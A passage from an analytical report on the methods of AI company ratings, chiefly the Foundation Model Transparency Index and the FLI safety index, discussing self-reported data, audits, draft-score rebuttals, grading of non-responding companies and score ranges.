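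The rule can produce odd scores, though. According to Wan and colleagues, no company gives detailed statistics on how much people use its flagship model. Yet Writer met all five indicators on usage data and IBM met four. Both companies explained that they lack key information from the businesses that deploy their models, so the rule probably accounts for a good part of these scores. Anthropic met only three, although Wan and colleagues call it a leader in this area for publishing an analysis of a million conversations. A reader comparing the percentages would conclude that the public knows more about how people use Writer's model than about how they use Anthropic's, which is very doubtful.

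It is also hard to judge whether a developer really can't know something. In 2024 AI21 Labs estimated that training its model had taken between 570,000 and 760,000 kilowatt-hours, even though it had trained the model partly on Google's chips. A year later it gave no estimate and referred readers to its cloud providers' sustainability programs. The team gave it no credit for energy or emissions, presumably because AI21 Labs had not said that it lacked the figures. If it had said so, it might have earned points without giving the kind of estimate it had made the year before.

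The exception for contracts is easier to abuse, because a developer helps write its own contracts. A company that prefers not to reveal where it licensed its training data can agree to a confidentiality clause and then cite it. The team could limit this by asking when the company signed the contract, which party wanted the clause and whether the company has since asked for permission to disclose. When a developer says it lacks a fact, the team could require it to ask its supplier and report the reply, or to give a rough estimate where possible.

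Showing these points separately would also help. Readers learn more from a score of 72 if they can see that it consists of 65 disclosures and seven facts held by others. The team could also see whether the number of these points grows as companies learn the rule.

### What an audit adds

University rankings have relied on self-reported data for much longer than AI indices have. U.S. News & World Report ranks universities partly on figures they supply. Columbia University, which shared second place in the ranking published in September 2021, had reported that 82.5% of its undergraduate classes had fewer than 20 students.

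Michael Thaddeus, a mathematics professor at Columbia, doubted this and several other figures. In *An Investigation of the Facts Behind Columbia's U.S. News Ranking* (2022), he estimated from the university's public online class directory that between 62.7% and 66.9% of classes were that small. Columbia at first defended its data, then decided not to submit any for the next edition, and U.S. News removed it from the existing ranking. In September 2022 the university acknowledged that it had used outdated or incorrect methods and put the share of small classes at about 57%. U.S. News ranked it 18th that month.

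U.S. News had relied on universities to report accurately, and 82.5% was plausible for a rich private university, so the formula treated it like a correct figure. One professor found the error by comparing the figure with a record the university kept for another purpose. He needed no special access or cooperation, so the publisher could have made the same comparison.

The comparison showed that the official figure was far too high, but Thaddeus's range was still several points above the number Columbia eventually gave. A public record can show that a claim is wrong, but finding the correct figure usually requires the organization's internal data and a check of how it did the counting. An auditor with access to that data can do this check.

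AI developers leave fewer public records of this kind. A rater can compare a claimed release date with a system card, or a description of a whistleblowing policy with a published code of conduct. But nobody publishes a directory of emergency drills, so the rater has to ask for documents to check claims like these, though it can do so selectively. If a company gives false answers to two of the institute's 35 questions, a rater that asks for proof of five randomly chosen answers has a 27% chance of picking at least one of the false ones. With ten answers, the chance is about 50%. The rater would do better still by focusing on the answers that raise the grade most, since companies have the most reason to exaggerate those.

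From January 2028, an Illinois law, SB 315, will require large developers of the most advanced models to hire an outside auditor every year. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, the auditor checks whether the developer has met its obligations on safety frameworks, and sees unredacted versions of everything the developer published under the law. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay for the audit, but the payment can't depend on the result. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

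These audits will cover only a small part of what the raters ask about. They won't show whether a training cost is correct or whether a company treats its critics fairly. But they bear directly on how far companies have implemented their safety frameworks, a question on which the institute's survey asks companies to rate themselves. Once the first reports appear, the institute could ask any company that has one for the auditor's finding and a list of the failures the auditor recorded, instead of a self-rating.

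## Letting developers contest draft scores

Scorers can misread an answer, overlook a page on a developer's website or apply a criterion more strictly to one developer than to another. Developers usually know best what they have published, so the FMTI team shows each one its draft scores before releasing them. This corrects many errors, but mostly ones that made a score too low, since a developer has little reason to report a point it did not earn.

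### The FMTI response phase in 2025

The team scored the 2025 reports in July and August. According to Wan and colleagues, the two scorers agreed 89.4% of the time, up from 85.3% in 2024 and 85.2% in 2023. Companies met about 41% of the indicators in the end, and two people awarding points at random at that rate would agree about 52% of the time by chance. The scorers' agreement was therefore a little over three quarters of the way from that chance level to perfect agreement.

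After settling their differences, the scorers sent each of the 13 companies an initial report with the company's disclosure, the draft score and the reason for that score on all 100 indicators. Companies had a week to send a first reply, compared with four to six weeks for writing a report. Many then exchanged long strings of e-mails with the team or met its members online, and this stage ran through August and September. The team then finalized the scores, sent each company its finished report for a last check and shared the release materials a few days early as a courtesy.

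On average, companies clarified, corrected or otherwise updated 18.9 indicators, and their scores rose by 9.71 points. AI21 Labs gained the most, rising 19 points from 47 to 66. Its draft score would have put it one point ahead of Anthropic instead of 20.

These averages probably don't cover all 13 companies. Every FMTI score is a whole number, so the changes must add up to a whole number, and seven is the only number of companies up to 13 that can give an average of 9.71 (68 points divided by 7). Seven companies wrote their own reports that year, so the averages most likely describe them. In that case, their mean score rose from about 44 to 54 during the response phase, which accounted for nearly a fifth of their final points. If the other six scores had stayed the same, the mean for all 13 companies would have risen by only about five points.

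### What a reply can change

A company's reply can show that the scorers misread a source they had, point to a public document they overlooked, or disclose a fact that nobody outside the company knew. In the first two cases, the draft score was wrong because the company had already met the indicator. In the third, the score was right when the team wrote it, and the company earned the point by disclosing the fact afterward.

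Wan and colleagues report the three together, so the 9.71-point rise doesn't measure how often the scorers were wrong. New disclosures may well account for much of it. The seven companies that filed reports chose their own evidence, so the scorers had fewer chances to overlook a document. A more likely problem is that a company's answer leaves out something the indicator requires. Meta, for example, gave the total chip hours for Llama 4 but not the number of chips. Supplying that number in a reply would have earned Meta the point without revealing any mistake by the scorers.

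The written reasons also show companies how to raise their scores. A company could file a thin report, read why it missed each point, and then add the minimum needed to earn it. This is compatible with the FMTI's aims, since the team describes the exchange as a way for companies to improve their disclosures step by step, and the public does learn more. But the final score then reflects what a company discloses after being told what is missing. Publishing the draft score beside it would also show readers how the company scored before that feedback.

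In 2023, the team counted only facts that were already public, so companies could use the rebuttal stage to correct a misreading or point to a document, but not to earn credit by revealing something new. A higher score after rebuttal was therefore evidence that the draft had been too harsh. In 2024, the team began to accept new facts and spent several months in contact with employees at many of the companies.

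### When only the company objects

Suppose a company truly meets 40 of the 100 indicators. The scorers miss four of these and wrongly credit three others, so the draft score is 39 (40 − 4 + 3). The company successfully disputes the four missing points but doesn't mention the three it did not earn, so its final score is 43.

| | Draft | Final |
|---|---|---|
| Points wrongly denied | 4 | 0 |
| Points wrongly awarded | 3 | 3 |
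| Indicators scored wrongly | 7 | 3 |
| Score (true value 40) | 39 | 43 |
| Error in the score | −1 | +3 |

The response phase corrected more than half of the wrong indicators but made the total less accurate. In the draft, mistakes that raised the total and mistakes that lowered it almost canceled out, and the company removed only one kind. The final report is therefore better for looking up a single fact, such as whether the company discloses its energy use, but the draft was better for comparing totals.

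Objections don't always make the total less accurate. Suppose the scorers had missed ten points and wrongly credited the same three. The draft score would have been 33, seven points too low, and the final score would again have been 43, only three too high. In general, successful objections to every missed point make the total less accurate when the scorers missed fewer than twice as many points as they wrongly awarded. The value of a response phase therefore depends on whether scorers tend to miss points or wrongly award them.

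When the FMTI team prepares a report itself, it seems to err mainly by failing to find relevant information, as Wan and colleagues conclude. For the six companies that filed nothing in 2025, the team searched public sources by hand and also ran an AI agent, built on Anthropic's Claude 4, under the same rules about sources. The agent found information the staff had missed on an average of 13 indicators per company, and the staff found information the agent had missed on eight. The team combined both sets of findings before scoring, which must have filled many of the gaps, but replies from the companies would probably still have made the scores more accurate.

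When a company writes its own report, it rarely leaves out evidence in its favor. It should therefore lose fewer points it deserved, and more of the remaining errors should be generous readings of its answers. Objections are then more likely to push the total too high. Yet these companies use the response phase most. Of the six companies that filed no report, Wan and colleagues name only Anthropic and DeepSeek as having engaged with the team at this stage.

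Companies sometimes have a reason to give up a point. The team publishes the reports, and a false statement about a product could mislead customers or help someone who sues the company, so a careful legal department would correct it even if the company lost a point. But many wrongly awarded points probably come from vague answers that the scorers accepted too readily, and lawyers would not ask the scorers to take those points away.

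The team made some changes of its own during the response phase to apply the criteria consistently across companies. Such changes can raise or lower a score, but Wan and colleagues describe them as few.

### EleutherAI's objections

Some of the most detailed objections to FMTI scores came from outside the companies. In October 2023, the month of the first edition, Lambert, Gyges and colleagues (2023) published *How the Foundation Model Transparency Index Distorts Transparency* on the blog of EleutherAI, a research group that releases open language models. Much of it attacks the idea of scoring transparency at all, and it warns that companies with enough staff could raise their scores by producing documents that tell readers very little. It also disputes individual scores, chiefly those of BLOOM-Z, an open model that the FMTI team had graded as the flagship of the company Hugging Face.

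EleutherAI rescored BLOOM-Z at 85%, while the highest score the FMTI team had given any company was 54. Some of EleutherAI's objections concern documents the team had overlooked. The team had marked BLOOM-Z as not disclosing who owned the computers used to train it, although this was in the model's research paper, linked at the start of its documentation. The team had also denied it points for describing its data, although its documentation linked directly to an extensive description. A response phase is well suited to catching errors like these.

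Other objections are about the criteria. BLOOM-Z lost points for having no rules on permitted users and behavior, but EleutherAI argued that the model's license covered these. This objection accounts for at least seven points. EleutherAI also counted more than ten indicators that make no sense for a model that anyone can download, such as the number of people affected by it. The 85% therefore reflects both corrected mistakes and disagreement about what the index should measure. The corrections are also as one-sided as a company's would be, since the authors acknowledged that they had worked on BLOOM-Z or belonged to institutions that had.

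The FMTI team had answered some of these points in correspondence, which the critics quote. On the privacy indicators, where BLOOM-Z had lost seven points, the team said it would award points to a developer that stated that it does not store or sell user data. EleutherAI thought it unreasonable to expect researchers to deny in advance everything someone might ask about. The team's answer is consistent, because a disclosure index has to rely on what developers disclose, but it favors companies with staff to write such statements.

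The two sides also disagreed about open weights. The FMTI team replied that a developer that releases its model's weights scores on six indicators. EleutherAI found that OpenAI's GPT-4, whose weights are private, had received five of the six. An earlier version of EleutherAI's post had overlooked the sixth point, for full access to the model, and EleutherAI added a note admitting the mistake.

Hugging Face had the chance to rebut the BLOOM-Z scores in 2023, but it had built the model with many other institutions in the BigScience collaboration. According to EleutherAI, four of the BLOOM-Z paper's 19 authors were affiliated with Hugging Face, three with EleutherAI and three with Yale. So most of the people who knew the documentation well were outside the company that received the draft.

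EleutherAI also objected to points that the FMTI team had awarded. GPT-4 received half of the available points for its methods and basic properties, although EleutherAI thought OpenAI had disclosed nothing of substance about how it made the model. The FMTI team may have had good reasons for awarding each of those points. But OpenAI had no reason to question them, so a response phase open only to the company being graded would never produce this objection.

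### Checking the points that nobody disputes

The simplest remedy is for the rater to recheck the points it awarded once companies have replied. Companies already look for points they were wrongly denied, so the rater can focus on the rest. The 13 final scores in 2025 add up to 529 points, so rechecking them at ten minutes each would take about 88 hours, which is modest for a project that took a year. If the check found two of the three wrongly awarded points in the example above, the final score would be 41 instead of 43. The company should have a chance to answer before it loses a point.

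If a developer persuades the team to accept a looser reading of an indicator, the team should also check other companies' scores and give the point to every company that gave a similar answer, including those that never replied. The team's 2025 changes for consistency were a first step toward this.

A second remedy is a public log of changes. EleutherAI complained in 2023 that the FMTI report left out how much the scores changed after the companies commented. It suggested recording each change in the index's online data repository, with the arguments for it and the name of the person who approved it. The 2025 paper gives the average changes and the largest one but not the reasons for them, so readers can't tell how many of AI21 Labs' 19 points came from newly published facts and how many from corrected scoring errors. A log entry for the chip indicator could be as short as "0 to 1, new disclosure,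 company added the number of chips", followed by the approver's name.

A log would also help explain inconsistent scores. Wan and colleagues give Anthropic's score as 46 in most places but 43 in one, and Meta's as both 31 and 28. Only the higher figures fit the published average, so the lower ones may be left over from an earlier round of scoring, which anyone could check with a dated list of changes.

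The main argument against a log is that companies might talk less freely if everything were public. Wan and colleagues say the repeated contact built trust, and some of that trust probably depends on employees being able to admit confusion in private. The log could leave out the e-mails and record only the outcomes. It would still reveal draft scores, which some companies would dislike, but a company that has corrected the rater's mistakes has little reason to be embarrassed by them.

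The rater also needs to hold replies to the same standard as reports. In an index of disclosure, an employee's explanation of a safety process on a call should earn no points until the company puts it in the published report, even if it convinces the scorer. In an index of conduct, the rater should be especially careful with new claims made in reply to a poor draft grade, because the company now knows which claims would help. A policy dated before the draft is much stronger evidence. It would also help if someone who had not taken part in the calls made the final decision from the written record, since it is awkward to refuse a point to someone after talking with them for an hour.

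Finally, the rater could invite objections from third parties. Rival companies, researchers and former employees have reasons to question points that the company being graded would be glad to keep. It would be safer to accept these objections after publication than to publish the drafts for comment, because journalists would report the draft ranking and any mistakes in it would spread before the team could fix them. The rater could then acknowledge each correction openly, as EleutherAI did with its own post. Rivals might send in many weak complaints, so the rater should require each one to name an indicator and link to evidence. Former employees may need a way to object anonymously.

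### The FLI index has no draft stage

The Future of Life Institute's accounts of its methods for the December 2024, December 2025 and July 2026 editions describe no step at which a company sees the evidence or its grades before publication. The schedules left little room for one. For the 2024 edition, the institute finished gathering evidence on November 27 and published the grades two weeks later. For the 2025 edition, it finished gathering evidence on November 8 and gave it to the reviewers on November 10, and they finished on November 20. In 2026, it finished gathering evidence and gave it to the reviewers on the same day, June 3.

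Letting companies check the draft would have caught some errors. In the July 2026 edition, the Future of Life Institute gives OpenAI's overall grade as a C in the results table and a C+ in the text. OpenAI scored 2.28, and a C+ corresponds to 2.3. The C is probably correct because the institute seems to round down. It gave Anthropic a C+ for a score of 2.66, although a B- corresponds to 2.7. OpenAI would presumably have noticed the discrepancy quickly. Meta could also have objected to the claim that only OpenAI had disclosed the timing of its outside tests.

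The grades are experts' overall judgments, not points with written definitions, so a company unhappy with a D could only try to persuade the reviewer to give it a D+. Companies with more staff would probably do better at this, which is a good reason not to let companies contest their grades. But the institute could ask companies to check the facts without showing them any grades. It already prepares grading sheets with the evidence on each company, and it could send each company its own sheets a week before the reviewers receive them. Institute staff would handle the corrections, and the reviewers would have no contact with the companies.

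Companies would still correct only the errors that lower their scores, so the staff would need to recheck the favorable evidence, starting with facts that only the company has vouched for. For instance, they could ask xAI to confirm or withdraw the old answers behind its whistleblowing rating.

Showing companies the evidence might also get replies from some that ignore the survey. DeepSeek has not answered any of the institute's surveys and did not file a report with the FMTI in 2025, but it did respond when the FMTI team sent it a draft. Correcting a draft takes much less work than filling in a questionnaire, and a company that finds a mistake about itself has a reason to reply.

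## Grading companies that do not reply

Raters cannot force companies to answer. In 2025, 16 of the 23 companies that the FMTI team contacted filed no report, and in 2026 four of the nine companies in the FLI index did not answer its survey. Raters then have to decide whether to grade these companies and what to assume about any information they could not find.

### Why companies stay out

Zhipu AI and Stability AI never answered the FMTI team's invitation, and 01.AI, Adobe, Apple, Baidu, Cohere, Microsoft and Nvidia declined it. A tenth company, which is not named, also went ungraded. Wan and colleagues report three of the reasons for declining but not which companies gave them. One company did not regard itself as an AI developer, a second thought this sort of transparency was inappropriate for companies that sell to other businesses, and a third was too busy.

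A company that mainly adapts other firms' models may fairly say it is not an AI developer, since it knows little about how those firms trained them. But the FMTI now gives credit for naming whoever holds the missing facts, so such a company could still earn points. A rater can also prevent some of these disputes by publishing the definition it uses to choose companies.

The objection about business customers is weaker. The three highest scorers in 2025 all sell mainly to businesses, and IBM, which came first, advertises the safety and governance of its Granite models. A company could reply that it gives customers the documents they need privately, under contract, but this doesn't help the regulators and researchers who also want to know how the company built its model.

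Lack of time is a plausible reason for not taking part in 2025, because the FMTI team rewrote most of its criteria for that year. Of the 100 indicators, 55 were new, 36 were adapted from old ones and nine stayed the same, so a company that had filed in 2024 could reuse little of its earlier report. This may explain part of the fall in participation, though nobody has tested it.

Wan and colleagues give no reason for Anthropic's decision not to file a report. They note that its staff engaged extensively with the team, so they can't tell whether the company put more or less effort into the index than in 2024. Anthropic came closest to explaining the decision in a sentence it gave for 27 of the 100 indicators, which describes the information as proprietary and cites competitive advantage and intellectual property. But Google filed a report even though it also cited trade secrets. Anthropic may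 simply have had less to gain, because it already publishes a lot. It finished fourth, ahead of four companies that wrote their own reports (Google, Amazon, OpenAI and Meta).

xAI's reason is also unknown. The Future of Life Institute notes that the company failed to submit a survey in 2026 for the first time since the index began, and offers no explanation. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral did not respond either, as Axios reported. Mistral was new to the index that year.

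Location also seems to matter. Wan and colleagues name five Chinese companies among those they contacted (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Zhipu AI, Baidu and 01.AI). None filed, even though the team had outside help in approaching Chinese companies. Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai, has answered the FLI survey, which is shorter and lets companies skip questions.

A company that does not take part may still have some contact with the rater. The acknowledgments in the FMTI paper thank six people at Mistral and two at xAI for their engagement, although neither company filed a report and the paper doesn't describe what those people did. A rater that records only "did not participate" treats a company that answered several e-mails the same as one that answered none.

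### Why companies join

A business that builds a product on someone else's model takes on some of the model's risks, so it may want to see evidence about training data and testing before it buys. Wan and colleagues suggest this as one reason companies that sell to businesses score highly. Ordinary chatbot users are less able to use such details.

Wan and colleagues suggest that the largest companies have a more defensive motive, wanting to avoid a very low rank but having little reason to aim for a high one. Their evidence is the scores of the five graded companies that belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body concerned with AI safety. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI scored between 31 and 46, in the middle of the table, while IBM scored 95 and xAI and Midjourney scored 14.

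The scores fit the theory, but they would look much the same if these companies faced similar lawsuits over training data and guarded similar secrets. Wan and colleagues know of no evidence that the Forum coordinates its members' disclosures. The sixth member, Microsoft, declined to take part and received no rank. A company that mainly wants to avoid a low rank can do so by declining, so fear of a low rank can bring companies in only if the rater also grades those that decline.

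Companies may also notice what their rivals do. Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, told Kulp in December 2025 that the industry had begun to take the index more seriously, since four of the five American companies now answered the survey. Meta, the exception, answered the next one. It may have been embarrassed to be the only one missing, but it had also reorganized its leadership, after which the institute's reviewers noticed a change in its attitude to the risks of advanced AI. Pressure from rivals has limits, since xAI stopped answering at the same time.

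A rater that wants to use this pressure has to be exact about who took part. In the institute's press release for that edition, *AI company safety practices fall short of public commitments*, Cumming (2025) wrote that five leading companies had participated in the survey "for the first time". OpenAI, xAI and Z.ai had already answered in July, so this can only mean that five companies had never answered at once before. The release also listed all eight graded companies as "participating companies", although Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud had not answered. Being listed as a participant gives a company that did not answer one less reason to fill in the next survey.

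### Leaving silent companies out

The simplest option is to grade only the companies that take part, as the FMTI team did in 2024. Every score is then based on the same kind of evidence, and the rater can't misjudge a company it knows little about.

But this rule lets companies avoid a low score by not replying, which makes the industry look better than it is. If the team had kept the rule in 2025, the average score would have been about 54 instead of 41, only slightly below the previous year's 58, because the companies with the least to show had not replied.

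As a compromise in 2025, the team graded six of the 16 companies that filed nothing. It chose xAI and Anthropic because they were at the technical frontier, DeepSeek and Alibaba as leading Chinese developers, Midjourney to represent image models and Mistral to represent Europe. These are sensible choices, but the other ten companies received no grade. A company that refused was therefore more likely than not to avoid a grade, though it could not know in advance whether it would.

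The Future of Life Institute chooses which companies to grade before it asks them anything, so a company can't get itself removed by ignoring the e-mail. For the 2026 edition, it consulted a public leaderboard of model capabilities on April 11, nine days before it sent out the survey. It also considered whether companies were still investing in frontier models, and included at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia. The FMTI team could do the same by publishing its list with the invitations and committing to grade every company on it, though it would need time for ten more rounds of desk research.

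### Grading from desk research

For the six companies that did not take part, the FMTI team returned to its 2023 method. It searched company websites, code repositories, model cards, research papers and reports to regulators, and copied what it found into a transparency report. It did not use press coverage, because the company might not have confirmed it.

In Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, for example, the first indicator covers how a developer acquires training data. The report names the Claude 4 system card as the most relevant document and quotes its list of sources: public web pages, third-party data, paid contractors' work, conversations with users who had opted in, and data that Anthropic generated itself. Anthropic received the point. Readers can check this entry against the system card, so it is easier to verify than many answers that companies write themselves.

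Searching works for facts that a company has published, but some indicators cover information that companies rarely publish, such as how they organize the teams that build a model. In an index of disclosure, a zero for such an indicator is accurate unless the information is public and the staff missed it.

Language makes such mistakes more likely. A Chinese-speaking member of the FMTI team did an extra round of searching for Alibaba and DeepSeek, but Wan and colleagues acknowledge that relying on English searches may still have lowered non-American companies' scores. Some indicators may also fit American companies better. For example, a Chinese developer may coordinate with its government in ways that the indicator on government coordination does not cover.

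Desk research is harder to interpret in an index of conduct, where a missing document doesn't show that a practice is missing. For the FLI index, for example, institute staff found no public record of retaliation or whistleblower disputes at DeepSeek, Mistral or Z.ai. Some reviewers concluded that there was little to evaluate, while others thought the absence of reported incidents was worth noting. All three companies received an F for governance and accountability. Alibaba Cloud received a D-, although the evidence included Alibaba's 2021 dismissal of an employee who had publicly accused her manager of sexual assault.

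The grades cover more than whistleblowing, so reviewers may have had good reasons for this order. But a clean record is weak evidence either way. Journalists write far more about Google and Meta than about DeepSeek or Mistral, so a small or distant company can have a clean record because nobody has looked. The institute tries to correct for some of this by giving reviewers a summary of Chinese AI regulation, which explains that Chinese companies may make fewer voluntary commitments partly because their regulators expect other things of them.

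### An AI agent as a second searcher

Searching for information on six companies took the FMTI team weeks, so it also tried its Claude-based AI agent. For each indicator, the agent received the definition, notes and example answer, and could make up to ten web searches, restricted to the company's own pages. It could also read PDFs, where developers often put technical details. It returned a score of 0 or 1, a confidence level, the evidence with links, and a list of what was missing.

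The team ignored the agent's scores and used only its evidence. Staff compared this with what they had found themselves, and marked for each indicator whether one side had found more or both had found about the same. These are the averages per company:

| Part of the index | Indicators | Staff found more | Agent found more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resources used to build the model | 34 | 2.8 | 0.5 |
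| The model and its release | 30 | 2.5 | 3.8 |
| Use of the model afterwards | 36 | 2.7 | 8.7 |
| Whole index | 100 | 8 | 13 |

The agent did best where the evidence is spread across many pages, such as usage policies, help articles and developer guides. The staff did better on training data and computing power, where the answer is usually in one or two long technical documents that need careful reading. For Mistral, the agent found more on 17 indicators and the staff on six. For Alibaba, each found more on 16. The agent did not do unusually well on Anthropic, whose model it ran on.

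Staff mostly erred by overlooking information, while the agent also returned passages that looked relevant but did not meet the indicator. Someone who knew the criteria well therefore had to check everything it found. Models have improved considerably since then, so the agent would probably do better against staff in a new test. A human check would still be worthwhile, because wrongly accepting a passage gives the company a point it has not earned and will not dispute.

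The rater can also use the two searches to estimate how many indicators have evidence that both missed. Suppose that, for one company, the agent and the staff both found evidence on 40 indicators, only the agent found it on 13 and only the staff found it on eight. The agent therefore found 40 of the staff's 48, or 83%. If it also found 83% of the evidence that the staff missed, its 13 come from a total of about 16, which leaves about three indicators with evidence that neither found.

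The true number is likely to be higher, since a document that is hard for one searcher to find is often hard for the other. The FMTI team's published figures can't be used for this estimate because they combine the indicators where both sides found the same evidence with those where both found nothing. Separating the two would be easy and would show readers how complete each search was. This matters most for Alibaba, because the two searches differed on 32 of its indicators, more than for any other company, and Wan and colleagues don't list it among the companies that replied to their drafts.

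### Giving the lowest mark

Some raters in other fields give the lowest mark to companies that don't reply. CDP, a nonprofit that asks companies every year to report on their environmental impact, grades the answers from A to D- and gives an F to companies that ignore the request or supply too little information to grade. CDP says the F does not mean a company's environmental record is poor.

On the CDP scale, the worst grade for an actual answer is D-, so an F can only mean that the company didn't provide the information. Many readers will still take it for a failing grade, as it is elsewhere. Reviewers for the FLI index already give an F for poor practice, so if the index also gave one for not replying, readers couldn't tell which the grade meant. A separate label such as "no reply" would avoid both problems.

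U.S. News went further with Reed College in Oregon, which stopped sending it data in 1995. According to *Is There Life After Rankings?* (2005), an *Atlantic* article by Colin Diver, then Reed's president, U.S. News gave the college the lowest possible value for several of the missing figures. Reed fell from the second quartile of its category to the bottom quartile in one year.

Reed's teaching had not changed that much in a year, so its new rank mainly reflected its refusal. The effect persisted in 2019, when statistics students at Reed reconstructed the formula and estimated that the college, then ranked 90th, would have been about 38th if the magazine had treated it like the others. Applicants could not easily see this from the list.

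Harsh treatment of this kind probably does persuade other institutions to keep sending data. But it also gives them a reason to send flattering data, as Columbia did, so readers get a higher response rate but a false ranking. AI developers can resist this pressure more easily than a small college can, because few customers use the FLI index to choose a chatbot. If a rater gave a well-known company an obviously unfair zero, the company could cite it to dismiss the whole index.

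### Scoring the refusal itself

A milder version keeps the evidence-based grade and adds a penalty for not answering, as the FLI index does with its survey engagement indicator. Equal weights give an idea of the stakes. Information sharing is one of six domains, so one of its ten indicators would make up a sixtieth of the overall score. The highest grade, A+, is worth 4.3 and an F is worth 0, so the difference between full credit and none is 4.3 ÷ 60, or about 0.07. That sounds trivial, but several companies in the Future of Life Institute's 2026 results are very close to each other or to a grade boundary:

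| Company | Answered the survey | Actual score and grade | If it had done the opposite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Yes | 2.01 (C) | 1.94 (C-) |
| Meta | Yes | 1.32 (D+) | 1.25 (D) |
| Z.ai | Yes | 0.88 (D-) | 0.81 (D-) |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | 0.87 (D-) | 0.94 (D-) |
| xAI | No | 0.65 (F) | 0.72 (D-) |

Under these assumptions, Z.ai finished above Alibaba Cloud only because it answered the survey, and xAI would have avoided a failing grade by returning it. Three of the nine overall grades would change.

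The reviewers choose their own weights, so some may have ignored the indicator and others may have given it much more than a tenth. They also grade in steps, so the effect would come in jumps. If five reviewers graded information sharing and one of them lowered Z.ai's grade by a single step of 0.3, its overall score would fall by 0.01, which would put it level with Alibaba Cloud. The order of those two companies therefore isn't meaningful.

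A company that does not reply can also lose points in more than one place. The grading scale for information sharing describes an A company as one that "fully cooperates with external evaluations" and an F company as one with "no credible cooperation". These phrases may refer to outside testing of models, but a reviewer could easily apply them to the survey as well. The company also loses any points its answers would have earned on other indicators. Google DeepMind's private whistleblowing policy, which the institute's staff rated 5.6 out of 10 based on survey answers, would have scored 0 without them. With equal weights, that indicator adds about 0.10 to the company's overall score, more than the credit for answering.

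It is reasonable for a company that does not reply to lose points indirectly when evidence about something that matters is missing. The separate credit for answering is harder to defend, because it records only whether a company submitted a response. Z.ai gets the same entry as OpenAI, even though Z.ai skipped the whole whistleblowing section. A company could earn the credit by answering a single question.

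The indicator also does not account for why a company did not reply. The institute is more careful with another voluntary scheme in the same domain, the reporting framework set up by the G7 group of wealthy countries. When a Chinese company has filed nothing under that framework, the institute notes on the grading sheet that the company is not based in a G7 country. For its own survey, the institute records only that it received no response.

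The institute doesn't need the indicator to show which companies didn't reply, because a row in the table at the top of its report already does. If the institute removed the indicator, replying would no longer affect a company's grade by itself, though the content of the reply still could.

### Reporting a range

All these methods produce a single number or letter, which hides how much the rater doesn't know. Suppose a company doesn't reply to a rater that uses 100 indicators. Through desk research, the rater finds that the company meets 30 and fails 45, but can't tell about the other 25. The true score could be anywhere from 30 to 55, depending on how many of those 25 the company meets.

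| Rule | Published result | What a reader may wrongly conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the company out | None | It was too unimportant to grade |
| Count unknowns as failures | 30 | It fails all 25 unknown indicators |
| Give the lowest mark | 0 | It meets no indicators at all |
| Count unknowns as failures and take off 5 points for silence | 25 | It does worse than the evidence shows |
| Report a range | 30 to 55 | It probably scores about 42 |

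The range is the only honest result of the five, but it makes ranking harder. This company certainly ranks below one that scores 60 and above one that scores 28, but nobody can say whether it is better or worse than one that scores 45. A complete ranking would be partly guesswork, which is inconvenient for journalists who want one.

If the rater needs to rank companies, it should use the bottom of each company's range, because ranking by the midpoint can reward silence. The silent company's range is 30 to 55, with a midpoint of 42.5. Suppose it now answers truthfully about ten of the unknown indicators and meets only two of them. Its range becomes 32 to 47 and its midpoint falls to 39.5, so replying would lower its score if the rater used midpoints. The bottom of its range rises from 30 to 32, and would rise to 36 if it met six of the ten. When the rater ranks by the bottom of the range,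 a truthful answer can never lower a company's position, and a company with good practices gains the most from replying.

The width of the range should depend on what the rater measures. In the FMTI it should be narrow, because a fact that two thorough searches fail to find is undisclosed for most practical purposes, and the only uncertainty comes from the few documents that both may have missed. In an index of conduct it can be very wide. If the institute's staff know nothing about a company's whistleblowing policy, the range should be 0 to 10, which gives readers very little information but is better than a plain 0 that may be false.

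The FLI reviewers give letter grades, so they can't simply count unknown indicators, but they could give two grades in each domain, the lowest and the highest that the evidence allows. DeepSeek's governance might get F and C, while both grades would be the same for its results on public safety tests, which don't depend on a reply. To limit the extra work for the seven reviewers, the institute could ask for two grades only where a company hadn't answered the survey.

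A published entry for a company that does not reply could read: "Public evidence shows that the company meets 30 of 100 indicators. Another 25 are undetermined, so its score could be from 30 to 55. The company received the questionnaire on April 20 and a draft of this entry on June 1. It replied to neither and gave no reason." The company can shorten the entry at any time by sending the missing facts. Until then, readers can see what the rater found and how hard the rater tried to find the rest.

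## Measuring how much taking part raises a score

Companies that take part in the two indices score higher than companies that don't. In the 2025 FMTI, participants averaged 54 points and non-participants 25. In the July 2026 FLI index, all five companies that answered the survey finished above the four that did not. Part of each gap comes from taking part, and part comes from differences between the companies that existed before anyone was invited. Nobody has measured the two separately, but the published scores allow some rough estimates.

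### The FMTI's rise in 2024

The FMTI average rose from 37 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024, the first edition in which companies filed reports. The team kept the same 100 indicators and the same standard for each, so easier questions can't explain the rise.

*The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) identifies the information that companies first made public during the grading. The companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. Some of it was too limited to earn a point, but the rest raised the average score by 14.2 points. Without those points, the average would have been about 44, still seven points above the 2023 average.

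About two of those seven points came from the team dropping Cohere and Inflection, which declined to file. The eight companies that stayed had already averaged about 39 in 2023. The other five points could reflect documents the scorers missed the first time, better documentation of newer models, or a real improvement.

The best published estimate of how much taking part raises a score is 14.2 points, but this could be too high or too low. Some companies told the team that they took part because customers had asked for more transparency, and these companies might have published some of the facts anyway, which would make the estimate too high. It could be too low because it leaves out public facts that the scorers would not have found without the company's report.

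Three companies come close to a controlled test, because the team graded them on the same model both times:

| Company | Model | 2023 | 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs | Jurassic-2 | 25 | 75 | +50 |
| Meta | Llama 2 | 54 | 60 | +6 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4 | 48 | 49 | +1 |

The companies, models and criteria stayed the same, and only about six months passed. The main difference was that the companies now wrote the reports. AI21 Labs published a great deal in its report and released its first model card for Jurassic-2 during the process. OpenAI's only new disclosure was about detecting machine-generated content. Subtracting 14 points from every company that filed therefore wouldn't correct for participation, because the effect ranges from almost nothing to half the scale.

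### The FMTI's fall in 2025

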